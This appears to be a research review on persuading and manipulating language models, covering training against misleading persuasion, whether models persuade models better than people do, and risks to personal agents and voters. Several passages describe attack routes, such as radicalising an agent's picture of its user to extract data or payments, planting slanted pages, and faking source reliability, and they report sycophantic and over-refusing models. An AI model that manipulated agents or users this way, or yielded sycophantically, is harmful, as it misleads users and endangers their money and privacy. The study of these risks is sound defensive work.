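Training the smaller model only to resist persuasion doubled its accuracy under misleading persuasion but made it reject most corrections. The same training didn't help the larger model even against misleading persuasion, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions.

The resist-only model was by far the worst at accepting corrections, but a test of misinformation alone would not have shown this. On that test it looked the safest, adopting false claims 15% of the time, compared with 23% for the balanced version and 61% for the untrained 70B model.

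Balanced training also helped models work in teams. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had the 70B model discuss trivia questions with the weaker 8B model. Both first answered independently, then the model that had gone first responded to the other's answer, so it had the first chance to give in. When the 70B model went first without balanced training, the weaker model often made it less accurate. The loss was 82% of the difference between the two models' scores before the discussion. With balanced training, the loss was 18% of that difference.

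The researchers also examined what made the trained 8B model change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision in about 96% of cases. Adding how confident each side sounded made almost no difference to the prediction. The model had apparently learned to switch when it gave the other answer a higher probability, which works as long as plausible answers are usually true.

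### Holistic DPO

Tan and colleagues applied the same principle to their three-message conversations in a method they call *Holistic DPO*. GPT-4o mini wrote replies that refuted misleading messages and accepted corrective ones. In the training pairs, the researchers marked these replies as better than Llama 3.1 8B's original ones. In other pairs, they marked the right answer as better when the question was repeated.

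The table compares this with resist-only training and with a prompt that told the model to be cautious and critical. "Accepted" is the percentage of wrong answers the model corrected, and "gave up" is the percentage of right answers it abandoned.

| Method | Knowledge: accepted | Knowledge: gave up | Safety: accepted | Safety: gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 97 | 72 | 94 |
| Cautious prompt | 99 | 95 | 87 | 81 |
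| Resist-only | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Holistic DPO | 89 | 74 | 70 | 14 |

On the safety questions, Holistic DPO raised accuracy after misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54% and left the model almost as open to correction. Training also raised the model's accuracy before any persuasion from 72% to 89%. Without that improvement, the same resistance would have left accuracy after persuasion at about 62%, so most of the gain came from the model keeping its right answers.

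On the knowledge questions, accuracy after misleading persuasion rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%. A model can often tell that an answer is safe just by reading it, but it needs to know some law to tell whether an answer to a legal question is right. The test used the same persuasion techniques as the training, and GPT-4o mini wrote most of the messages in both, so the trained model might do worse against an unfamiliar persuader.

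### Weighing the source

When a model can't judge an answer directly, it can still use information about the source. Yang and Yeung (2026) argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that training against sycophancy usually ignores this information, because the training pairs don't depend on whether the source is reliable.

Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on puzzles in which a source contradicted the model's answer. Putting more weight on accepting the source's answer raised how often the model followed a reliable source from 0% to 97%. But how often it rejected a source no more accurate than a coin flip fell from 85% to 0%. Persuasion-balanced training partly avoided this trade-off, probably because its models were answering trivia questions they knew something about and could judge the answers themselves.

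Yang and Yeung then trained the model to follow a rule. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model gives its own a probability *p*. A source that is right with probability *r* supports the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the model's answer become

p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

These odds are below 1 to 1 only when *r* is greater than *p*, so the model should change its answer only then. If a source is right 75% of the time, a model that is 70% sure of its answer should change it, but a model that is 80% sure should not.

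Preference optimisation on such cases raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%, while imitation training on the same answers reached only 50%. The trained model was somewhat too reluctant to change its answer. It could apply the rule when reliability was given as a percentage, but mostly failed when the source was described as right in "3 of 4" cases. More seriously, it relied on the reliability stated in the source's message rather than on a separate record of the source's accuracy. A dishonest source could presumably exploit this by exaggerating its reliability.

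### Without an answer key

All of these methods need someone to specify in advance when the model should yield. Persuasion-balanced training can score a reply only if its correctness is known, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to questions with known answers. Yang and Yeung's rule depends on how often a source is right. Neither correct answers nor accuracy rates for sources are available for questions of value.

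Using a model trained on trivia doesn't solve the problem. If it still switches to whichever answer it finds more plausible, its political leanings could determine which arguments persuade it. A liberal-leaning model might accept liberal arguments as corrections and resist conservative ones as errors.

The safety results also show that the answer key can include value judgments. Such judgments partly determine what counts as a safe answer, and training made the model much better at defending safe answers. A developer could presumably use a party's platform as the answer key, and the model would learn to treat arguments for the platform as corrections and arguments against it as misleading.

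A developer could instead train a model to update on the factual parts of a political argument and leave the value judgment alone, or to follow the company's rules on political neutrality. The developer could also reward the model for shifting equally far in response to equally good arguments from opposite sides. Someone would then have to decide which arguments are equally good, and people who disagree about a policy often disagree about that too.

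## Do models persuade models better than people do, and why

The *persuader asymmetry* is the difference between how far model persuaders and human persuaders shift the same target model under the same conditions. No published experiment appears to have measured it on political issues, so the claim that models are better persuaders depends on comparing separate experiments.

### What differs between the experiments

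The first column of the table describes Jiang and colleagues' debates between people and GPT-4o. The second describes the conversations between pairs of models in Geng and colleagues' experiment. The third describes the debates in which Nogueira and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 play a user with strong opinions.

| | People against GPT-4o | Models against each other | A model posing as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
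| Target | GPT-4o | GPT-5 and three others | 13 models |
| Topics | Everyday policy questions | Moral dilemmas and unsafe requests | Politics, science and philosophy |
| Starting position | Assigned, at one end of the scale | The target's own | The target's own |
| Length | At least five messages from the person | Up to ten rounds | Five exchanges |
| Measure | Rating from 1 to 5 | Rating from 0 to 100 | Verdict of a judge model |
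| Result | 30% to 37% of the scale | 9 to 36 points | On the user's side at the end in 78% of debates |

The answer depends on which models are compared. GPT-5 moved about as far under model persuaders as GPT-4o did under human ones, so that comparison shows no difference between models and people. Claude Sonnet 4 moved only about half as far, which would make people the better persuaders. The 78% in the last column doesn't show that models persuade better, because it counts how often a target ended on the user's side rather than how far it moved.

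The different starting positions alone could distort the comparison. GPT-4o could move across the whole scale, while a model that rates a statement at 70 can fall by at most 70 points. GPT-4o was also assigned a role and allowed to change its mind, which probably made the human persuaders look more effective.

The targets also differed, and in the experiments by Laustsen and colleagues the choice of target mattered more than the choice of persuader.

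### A rule-based target

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested whether persuaders work out what their target knows and wants. People and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, tried to persuade the same computer program, which was not a language model.

Each conversation concerned three policy proposals, for example on AI regulation, and each proposal affected three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knew all nine effects, but the target knew only five. The target would choose the persuader's proposal if it learned two particular missing effects, but a different proposal if it learned all four, so the persuader had to decide what to leave out.

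The target was a bot with fixed preferences. It changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal score better on those preferences, so flattery, repetition and eloquence had no effect. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

o3 did very well when it could see the bot's preferences and what the bot already knew, but no better than chance when it had to find these out by asking. People did moderately well in both versions. An earlier paper by the same group, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), found a similar pattern with the older model o1-preview, which people beat by 11% when the preferences were hidden.

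Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people, who first played its role and later acted on their own views. This time o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see information about its target. The same model had failed with the bot when it had to ask questions, so it probably persuaded people through something other than understanding them, such as rhetoric.

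Whether people or models persuade better therefore depends on the target. A language model has no fixed table of preferences, and its answers change with wording and repeated pressure, so in this respect it is probably closer to the human targets than to the bot. That is a guess, though, and newer models may also be better at asking questions than o3 was.

### Whether models are easier to persuade than people

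A separate question is whether the same model persuader changes models' opinions more than people's. A larger effect on models would not show that models are better than people at persuading models, because human persuaders might also change models' opinions more than people's.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested this question in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, using chatbots and written statements that promoted environmentally friendly behaviour. The study compared about 1,130 American adults with two groups of similar size in which a model played each participant. The model received the real participants' traits in the *simulated* group and invented profiles in the *synthetic* group.

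People's scores on a questionnaire about sustainable consumption rose by about 1.7% of the scale, while the simulated participants' scores rose by 14% and the synthetic participants' by 25%. Most of the other measures showed differences in the same direction.

These models were playing personas, so the results show how a model expects a person to react to persuasion, or how it acts out such a reaction, not a change in the model's own stated position. This is especially clear from participants' reports of how much single-use plastic they used, which they gave before and after the conversation. A few minutes of chat can't change past behaviour, and people's answers barely moved, but the simulated participants' answers fell by 21% of the scale and the synthetic participants' by 17%. Doudkin and colleagues suggest that the models were giving socially desirable answers.

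A given text probably changes a model's opinion more than a person's, at least for the older models in these experiments. The debates that Rennard and colleagues showed to both people and models also support this conclusion.

### A worked example of the missing experiment

In an invented experiment, researchers collect arguments against a higher minimum wage, some written by people and some by a model. They show each argument to the same target model twice, in separate conversations, and change only the *source label*, which is what the target is told about the author. The table gives the average shift in the target's opinion, in points out of 100, minus the shift in a control condition.

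| | Label: a person wrote this | Label: a model wrote this |
|---|---|---|
| Text by a person | 8 | 7 |
| Text by a model | 15 | 14 |

Model-written text has an effect 7 points larger than human-written text, whether it is labelled as written by a person (15 versus 8) or by a model (14 versus 7). Labelling either kind of text as model-written reduces its effect by 1 point. If the researchers had used only truthful labels, they would have compared 14 with 8 and found a 6-point difference, without knowing that it combined a 7-point gain from model authorship with a 1-point loss from the model label.

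When the researchers cut the model's texts to the length of the human ones, the shifts fell to 10 points with the human label and 9 with the model label. Authorship then added only 2 points, so length accounts for 5 of the original 7. "Length" includes everything the extra words contained, such as more facts and arguments. To separate the effect of this content from that of length alone, the researchers could pad the short texts with filler and see whether the shifts increase again.

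The numbers add up because the label has the same effect in both rows. In a real experiment, a model label might matter for a stiff, list-like text but not for a chatty one, and the effect of authorship would then depend on the label.

Smaller effects would also take more conversations to detect. If single conversations vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the researchers would need about 64 conversations in total for an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point effect of authorship, and about 3,100 for the same chance of detecting the 1-point effect of the label.

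People might write differently in a live debate when they know they are arguing with a model, so the researchers would have to vary what they tell the persuaders about the target as well as what they tell the target about the persuaders.

### Human and model persuaders with human targets

Researchers have often tested whether language models or people are better at persuading humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found no consistent difference, though results varied a lot between studies. A statistical model that combined features such as the type of conversation and the language model used explained 82% of this variation. But there were few studies, and a statistical model with many features can fit a few studies well even if those features aren't the real causes of the variation.

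Other experiments have found models more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), persuaders tried to talk people into a right or wrong answer on an online quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more successful than human persuaders who had a financial incentive, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people agreed with models in 83% of trials and with human persuaders in 65%.

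*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, with four experiments and 6,923 people as targets. In the first three experiments, the targets rated a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or a model, and then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

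The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the model that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the model would have written in their place.

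The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, in points relative to the control group.

| Persuader | Shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Models held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| Models without limits | 13 to 14 |

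The models without limits beat every group. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the models' average. After 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the lead was smaller in absolute terms. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for one with a professional canvasser.

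This is strong evidence that current models are better than people at persuading people in text. Whether they are also better at persuading other models depends on what causes the advantage.

### More information and longer messages

In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made some models roughly match the debaters' message length and reply time, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

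Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of factual claims a persuader makes. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted models made about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and predicted the effect better than the number of words did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

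The number of claims doesn't explain one comparison. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each debater's conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, and used roughly a quarter more words in total because their conversations lasted longer, but they were only as persuasive. Claim for claim, the debaters were apparently at least as persuasive as the models. This is consistent with a regression by Hackenburg and colleagues that included the restricted models and held the number of claims constant. In it, people came out 1.4 points ahead, although this could be chance (p = 0.07).

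The restriction made messages shorter, slower and less informative, so the tie can't show which of these changes removed the advantage.

Information is a less convincing explanation when the target is a model. A person who hears 37 claims about immigration policy has probably never heard some of them, while a large model's training data contains most of the common arguments. The models Cisneros-Velarde tested did not reliably respond to extra points. Bare assertions persuaded the small models tested by Tan and colleagues about as often as evidence did, and novel content did not help persuade the models tested by Chen and colleagues.

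There is better evidence that length itself matters to models. Longer Reddit replies persuaded them more often, and in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, meaningless filler worked nearly as well as real reasoning. Long messages also don't bore or tire a model. Length could therefore help model persuaders with both people and models, since people may learn something from the additional claims, while a model may respond partly to length itself. If so, a person could close much of the gap with model persuaders by pasting in longer messages.

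### Persistence and confident wording

A model persuader doesn't get annoyed or lose interest, so it can continue for as long as the conversation lasts. Bozdag (2026), summarising her group's experiments in *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded*, reports that models' opinions shift more as persuasion continues over several turns. Nogueira and colleagues found the same when simulated users kept asking for an opinion.

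This shows that persistence works on models, but people can be persistent too. Four or five messages are enough for most of the effect, and the people who debated GPT-4o had to send at least five. A model's ability to keep arguing would matter more in conversations of 50 or 100 turns, which none of these experiments had.

The experiments with human targets also give little support to this explanation. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the restricted models and 6.5 with the unrestricted ones, yet the unrestricted models moved people 4.2 points further. In the quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive as people encountered it repeatedly, while human persuaders did not. This decline may not occur when the target is a model, because a model doesn't remember earlier conversations unless someone supplies them.

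Confident wording is another possible cause. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* found that Claude's messages expressed more conviction than people's and suggests that this may explain its success. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and also fewer hedging words. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' advantage.

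The only evidence on whether confidence persuades models comes from Reddit, where definitive words such as "certainly" made no clear difference to whether models accepted a reply. Counting such words misses other signs of confidence, such as never conceding a point. Researchers could test the effect of confidence by having a model rewrite the same argument in a confident and a hesitant version, then showing both to the same target.

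### A preference for model-written text

Models may respond better to text by other models because of how it is written. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked which product to buy. They repeated this with abstracts of scientific papers and asked which paper to include in a literature review. They showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

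GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description 88% of the time, and Mixtral 8x22B did so 95% of the time. Research assistants who didn't know who had written the descriptions chose GPT-4's 28% of the time. The difference was much smaller for abstracts. All but the smallest model chose the GPT-4 abstract in 70% to 82% of cases, and the research assistants chose it in about 65% of the cases where they had a preference.

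The abstracts are probably more relevant to persuasion, because they summarise reasoning and Laurito and colleagues kept the two versions at about the same length. They call the evidence of bias inconclusive for abstracts, since GPT-4 may simply write better ones.

A model might favour its own writing in particular, which would give only copies of itself an advantage over people, or model-written text in general, which would give any model that advantage. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed data from the published version of this experiment, in which five models each judged text by all five. For each kind of item, he arranged the results in a five-by-five grid, with writers as rows and judges as columns. If models favour their own writing, the diagonal cells, where a model judges its own text, should have higher values than the others.

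Models preferred their own product descriptions to human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions to human ones 77.5% of the time. Across products, abstracts and film summaries, models favored their own text over human text by 1.9 percentage points more than they favored other models' text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study had a 97% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. The general preference for model-written text was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

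Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that the result bears on his business. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, but he cites newer work that mostly agrees. Wu, Zhong and colleagues compared the rules by which Gemini, GPT and Claude favour one web page over another, and found that 79% to 84% of the rules were common to all three. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers, and found that eight favoured their own answer and nine favoured the other. Some experiments do find that models favour other models from the same company, by 3 to 12 points.

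A shared preference for a writing style could make models better than people at persuading other models, but it may affect political positions less than product choices. A model choosing between descriptions of two nearly identical products may rely on style because it has little else to go on. On abortion or taxes, it already has a default answer, which a preferred style may not be enough to change.

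People may share this preference. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), three models wrote counterarguments to ChangeMyView posts. Crowdworkers compared these with human replies that had changed the poster's mind, and in 83% of cases judged the model's reply more likely to do so. The models' replies consistently expressed trust in the poster. Trust was also one of the two approaches that worked best on the Llama 2 climate sceptic in Breum and colleagues' experiment, so a warm tone may be partly why both people and models prefer model-written arguments. However, the crowdworkers were only predicting someone else's reaction, and none of these experiments measured whether a model changed its position more after reading a model's text than after reading a person's.

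### What the target believes about the author

Models' judgments of a text can depend heavily on who they are told wrote it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, including lockdowns and the status of Taiwan. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement ten times, once with no information about the author and nine times with different author labels, such as "a person", "a person from China" or the name of one of the models.

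Without a label, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge, so the models already shared most of the views in these statements. When a model seems to find another model's writing convincing, it may be responding to the style, or it may already agree with the content.

The labels had their largest effects when they gave a nationality. On international relations, attributing a statement to a person from China lowered agreement, compared with no label, by about 24 percentage points for DeepSeek's model, about 14 for xAI's Grok 2 and less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's model gave one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support China's official position.

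Three of the four models agreed with a statement less, on average, when told they had written it themselves. DeepSeek's model gave 50% agreement to two statements by Grok 2 in favour of Taiwanese independence, but 0% when told they were its own. Naming a model as the author can therefore make a text less persuasive, particularly if the target compares the text with what it thinks that author ought to say.

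These are ratings of statements rather than shifts after an argument, and Taiwan is an extreme example. The ratings show that a label alone can have a large effect on some topics and almost none on others, so the 1-point loss in the invented example isn't necessarily typical. When Laustsen and colleagues swapped the sources of two models' explanations, the content mattered more than the label, but their tasks weren't political.

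People's reactions to labels saying whether an AI or a person wrote a message are a poor guide to models' reactions. Stanford University (2025) reports that Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to opposing messages when they believed an AI had written them, because they saw AI as better informed and less intent on persuading them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports that a record of being helpful made model persuaders more successful but barely affected human ones. A target model may have learned similar beliefs about AI from its training text, or learned to be wary of machine-written claims.

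### People who don't expect a model to listen

The asymmetry could also arise because people try less hard to persuade a model. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes studies with Jung in which participants discussed everyday opinions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

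Participants who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less, and the chatbot persuaded them more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in its code, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

If people make weaker arguments to a model because they expect to fail, an experiment would underestimate how well they could persuade it. But Tomaino and Jung's participants were defending their own views in a casual conversation. Nobody had asked them to persuade the chatbot, and a clear goal or a cash prize might remove the difference. The people who debated GPT-4o changed its opinions considerably, even though many of them may have doubted that they could.

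Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached debaters shifted people's opinions roughly twice as much as ordinary online workers did. A model that beats people paid $3 for a debate might therefore have a much smaller lead over people with practice, preparation and something to win.

People who think it is pointless to argue with a model will probably make less effort and write less. Cutting a model's messages to the length of theirs would therefore wrongly count some of the effect of effort as an effect of length. Researchers could avoid this by telling some of the human persuaders that the target is a person. If those persuaders write longer messages and move the model further, low expectations explain part of models' advantage over people.

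### Why sycophancy predicts the opposite

Post-training rewards models for replies that human users like, so a sycophantic model should defer more to a person than to another model. If sycophancy were the main cause of the shifts in opinion, telling the model that its persuader is another model would make them smaller.

The target models in Nogueira and colleagues' debates, though, had good reason to treat the persuading model as a human user. The large shifts may therefore come partly from sycophancy towards an apparent person, and are not evidence that models have a special influence over each other.

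Models may also defer less to users than to sources that seem credible, as Shapira and colleagues found on factual questions. If this holds for politics, a persuader identified as a model with a reputation for accuracy could change a target model's opinions more than an ordinary user could.

A target that is very easily persuaded can hide the asymmetry between model and human persuaders. Llama 4 Maverick gave up every position that Claude Opus 4.6 argued against, so no persuader could have done better, and people might have done just as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up few positions whichever model argued with it, which leaves few changes to compare. The asymmetry would be easiest to measure in targets between these extremes, which change position often enough to show a difference but resist weak arguments.

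## What shifting opinions mean for manipulation

Someone who can change a model's political answers could harm people in several ways. They could use a persuasive model to influence a *personal agent*, a model that handles messages, bookings or payments for a user. They could publish slanted material for models to find when they research a question. Or they could shift a model's position in the hope that it will pass the new position on to the people who talk to it. Each method works only if several steps succeed, and experiments have tested only some of those steps.

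### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

A change of opinion isn't harmful in itself. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both, partly because people or AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative strategies. It describes a manipulated person as feeling "played" and unable to understand their own motives in hindsight.

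That description is hard to apply to a model, because a model's account of its own motives is unreliable. It is more practical to check whether the model's answer depends on the reasons it receives. On factual questions, Tan and colleagues found that a bare claim overturned small models' correct answers about as often as evidence did. Even an honest persuader would therefore have changed those models' answers mostly through something other than reasons.

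When the target is a person, a single conversation can contain both persuasion and manipulation. The models that beat elite debaters made more factual claims than a listener could check during a short chat, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones. A persuader can also mislead with true statements by leaving out those that support the other side.

### Making a persona more extreme

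*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on attacks against personal agents. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, played a person while another copy, the *influencer*, tried to make that person's beliefs more extreme. Each of the 3,309 personas was based on a real respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. One was "Yolanda Cruz", a 34-year-old part-time secretary with three children who is slightly conservative and doesn't trust people easily.

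In an opening conversation, the influencer identified a belief that mattered to the persona, such as that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being. The target then named a related belief, for example that meaningful work is essential for mental health. The target also chose the belief that resonated with it least from a list of ten that included "Tea is a more relaxing beverage than coffee".

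The main conversations lasted 30 turns. In the *resonance* condition, the influencer reinforced the important belief, and in the *persuasion* condition it promoted the unimportant one. Each had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target six questions and kept the answers out of the conversation:

- how important the belief was to it
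- how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents of the belief
- how much money it would give each month to support the belief
- how many hours a week it would spend on the belief
- whether it would join a protest for the belief that might turn violent
- whether it would go to war to defend the belief

Both conditions raised all six measures relative to their controls, although persuasion had only a small effect on violent protest, which appeared after about ten turns. To compare the two conditions, Seckin and colleagues calculated

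Δ = (R₁ − R₀) − (P₁ − P₀)

Here R₁ is the average answer after the influencer reinforced the important belief, and R₀ is the average in the matching control. P₁ and P₀ are the same averages for the unimportant belief. Δ was positive on every measure, so reinforcing the important belief had a larger effect than reinforcing the unimportant one. The influencer could also use one of seven set tactics, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims. All seven worked in the resonance condition, but none was the most effective on every measure.

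The difference between reinforcement and persuasion may depend less on prior commitment than on the beliefs themselves. The important beliefs in the published examples concern things like work, money and health, while the unimportant ones include when to take a shower. Few personas would come to feel strongly about such trivial matters, however skilled the influencer. A fairer test would push the same belief on some personas who care about it and others who don't.

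Δ was also positive from the start of the conversations. Seckin and colleagues attribute this to the targets' existing preference for the important belief, but that preference would raise R₁ and R₀ equally, so it can't explain the early gap between them.

The influencers' instructions may have inflated some of the effects. Under its prompt, the radicalising influencer would pay $10,000 a month for the belief and spend 80 hours a week on it, while the neutral influencer's prompt set both numbers to zero. If the influencers mentioned these numbers, the targets may simply have copied them.

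Seckin and colleagues try to rule out this kind of drift by measuring the related belief. Its scores rose with those of the important belief, while scores for the unimportant belief stayed fairly stable and low. The change was therefore specific to a topic, but copying could produce the same pattern. A target that has just offered $10,000 for satisfying jobs might well offer the same for meaningful work. Giving both influencers the same numbers, or none, would be a better check.

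### The persona's opinion and the model's own

Yolanda Cruz is a character played by Llama 3.1 8B, and the model generated the amount of money she offers after a conversation that encouraged her. The experiment shows that the model will write a more extreme character under these conditions. The answer it would give without a persona may not have changed at all.

The target sometimes dropped the character and said that it was an AI without feelings, time or money. This almost never happened in the early turns, but it made up 6% to 8% of replies by the end. Seckin and colleagues suggest that the beliefs may have become extreme enough to trigger the model's safety training. Removing these replies did not change the overall pattern.

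Researchers could test whether the conversation also changes the model's default answer. After the conversation, they would remove the persona from the prompt, ask the model for its own view, and compare its answer with one obtained the same way after a neutral conversation. If the default answer had also changed, the conversation would be affecting more than the role. Seckin and colleagues did not run this test, and most of the important beliefs they publish are not political.

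For a personal agent, though, the persona may matter more than the model's default views. Such an agent should act as its user would want, so a distorted picture of the user could lead to bad decisions even if the model's own views haven't changed. Seckin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to reveal private information or start a payment.

For that outcome, as well as changing the agent's stated beliefs, the attacker has to be able to reach the agent, the conversation has to remain in its context or memory when it acts, and the agent needs permission to spend money without the user checking. The target models in this experiment only named a sum. But Geng and colleagues found that models' actions in simulated tasks changed along with their stated positions, though at different rates. Neither experiment involved a real user with something to lose, and sending a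 false invoice might be easier for a thief than encouraging an agent for 30 turns.

### Slanted reading

A manipulator who never talks to the agent could still influence what it reads. The reading experiments by Geng and colleagues give some evidence that slanted texts can change a model's stated position.

There is less evidence for the steps before and after that link. The researchers chose which book each model would read or research, whereas a manipulator would have to get the model to find planted pages ahead of competing sources. The shift in opinion would then have to affect what the model tells its user. A model could change its own answer on gun control and still write a balanced summary of the evidence.

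A model can also mislead a user without changing its stated position. Suppose a user asks for a summary of research on rent control, and most of the pages the model finds come from one lobby group. A faithful summary of those pages would mislead the user, but measuring the model's opinions before and after it reads them would not detect this. Researchers could instead have a model write the same report with and without the lobby group's pages, then compare which facts and arguments each version leaves out.

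### Models that talk to voters

Aldahoul and colleagues tested a separate question, whether a model's politics influence its users, with 1,523 American adults. Each participant considered a proposal on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and said whether they supported or opposed it. Most had a three-minute chat with a model before answering.

For each topic, the researchers picked models whose survey answers were among the most conservative or most liberal. In the *unsteered* chats, they used the system prompt only to instruct the model to stay on topic and behave naturally. In the *steered* chats, they instructed it to argue for its side. Participants couldn't see which version they had, and the steered models looked like ordinary sources of information. The study also included chats with a balanced model and a control condition with no chat.

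The table shows how far people moved towards the side of the model they talked to. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and the last column gives the change in percentage points.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with a side | 1.48 | 1.28 to 1.72 | +3.5 |
| Unsteered models | 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.17 | −0.2 |
| Steered compared with unsteered | 3.36 | 2.46 to 4.61 | +10.6 |

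The overall effect of 3.5 points is therefore an average of a large effect in some chats and roughly none in others, so it would change with the share of steered chats.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that unsteered models had no detectable effect, and that the interval for these models excludes the smallest effect they had registered in advance as meaningful, an odds ratio of about 1.56. If odds ratios convert to points at the same rate as in the other rows, that threshold is about 4 points, and the interval runs from about −1.8 to +1.4 points.

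An effect of one point is therefore still possible. The researchers compare their results with estimates that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 to 2.3 points on average. Policy opinions and vote choice are different outcomes, but an unsteered model could have as much influence as a weak advertisement without this experiment detecting it.

The unsteered models may also have had little opinion to pass on, since models mostly gave neutral replies when Aldahoul and colleagues tested them on real users' political questions. Three minutes is also a short time, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. They expect the effect of a single chat to fade, but note that people return to the same assistant repeatedly, which could renew a small effect or let it build up.

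People moved about 6 points less when a model argued against their own party than when it argued for it. The researchers had predicted no difference, and the result was not reliable in either the steered or the unsteered chats alone, so it needs repeating. If it holds, a slanted chatbot would be better at strengthening people's existing loyalties than at persuading the other side.

The researchers steered these models with a system prompt, not by arguing with them. The company running a chatbot can write that prompt, but an ordinary user can't. The experiment therefore shows that an operator can influence its users, but not that an outsider can do so by persuading the model first. A shift caused by one user's arguments would reach other users only if it outlasted the conversation or happened in a group chat.

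Someone who presses a chatbot until it agrees may become more certain of their own view, even if no one is trying to manipulate them. Seckin and colleagues cite earlier research in which uncritical agreement from a model made people's attitudes more extreme. However, Frantzi and colleagues found no detectable link between sycophancy and opinion change in their study of spoken conversations about feminism.

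### Suggestions while people write

A model can also influence people without debating them. A study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 used a writing assistant that offered slanted suggestions for finishing sentences. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2,582 people wrote about important social issues in two experiments. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant moved towards its position.

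UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. It influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as static text did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect.

This extends an earlier experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Participants with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

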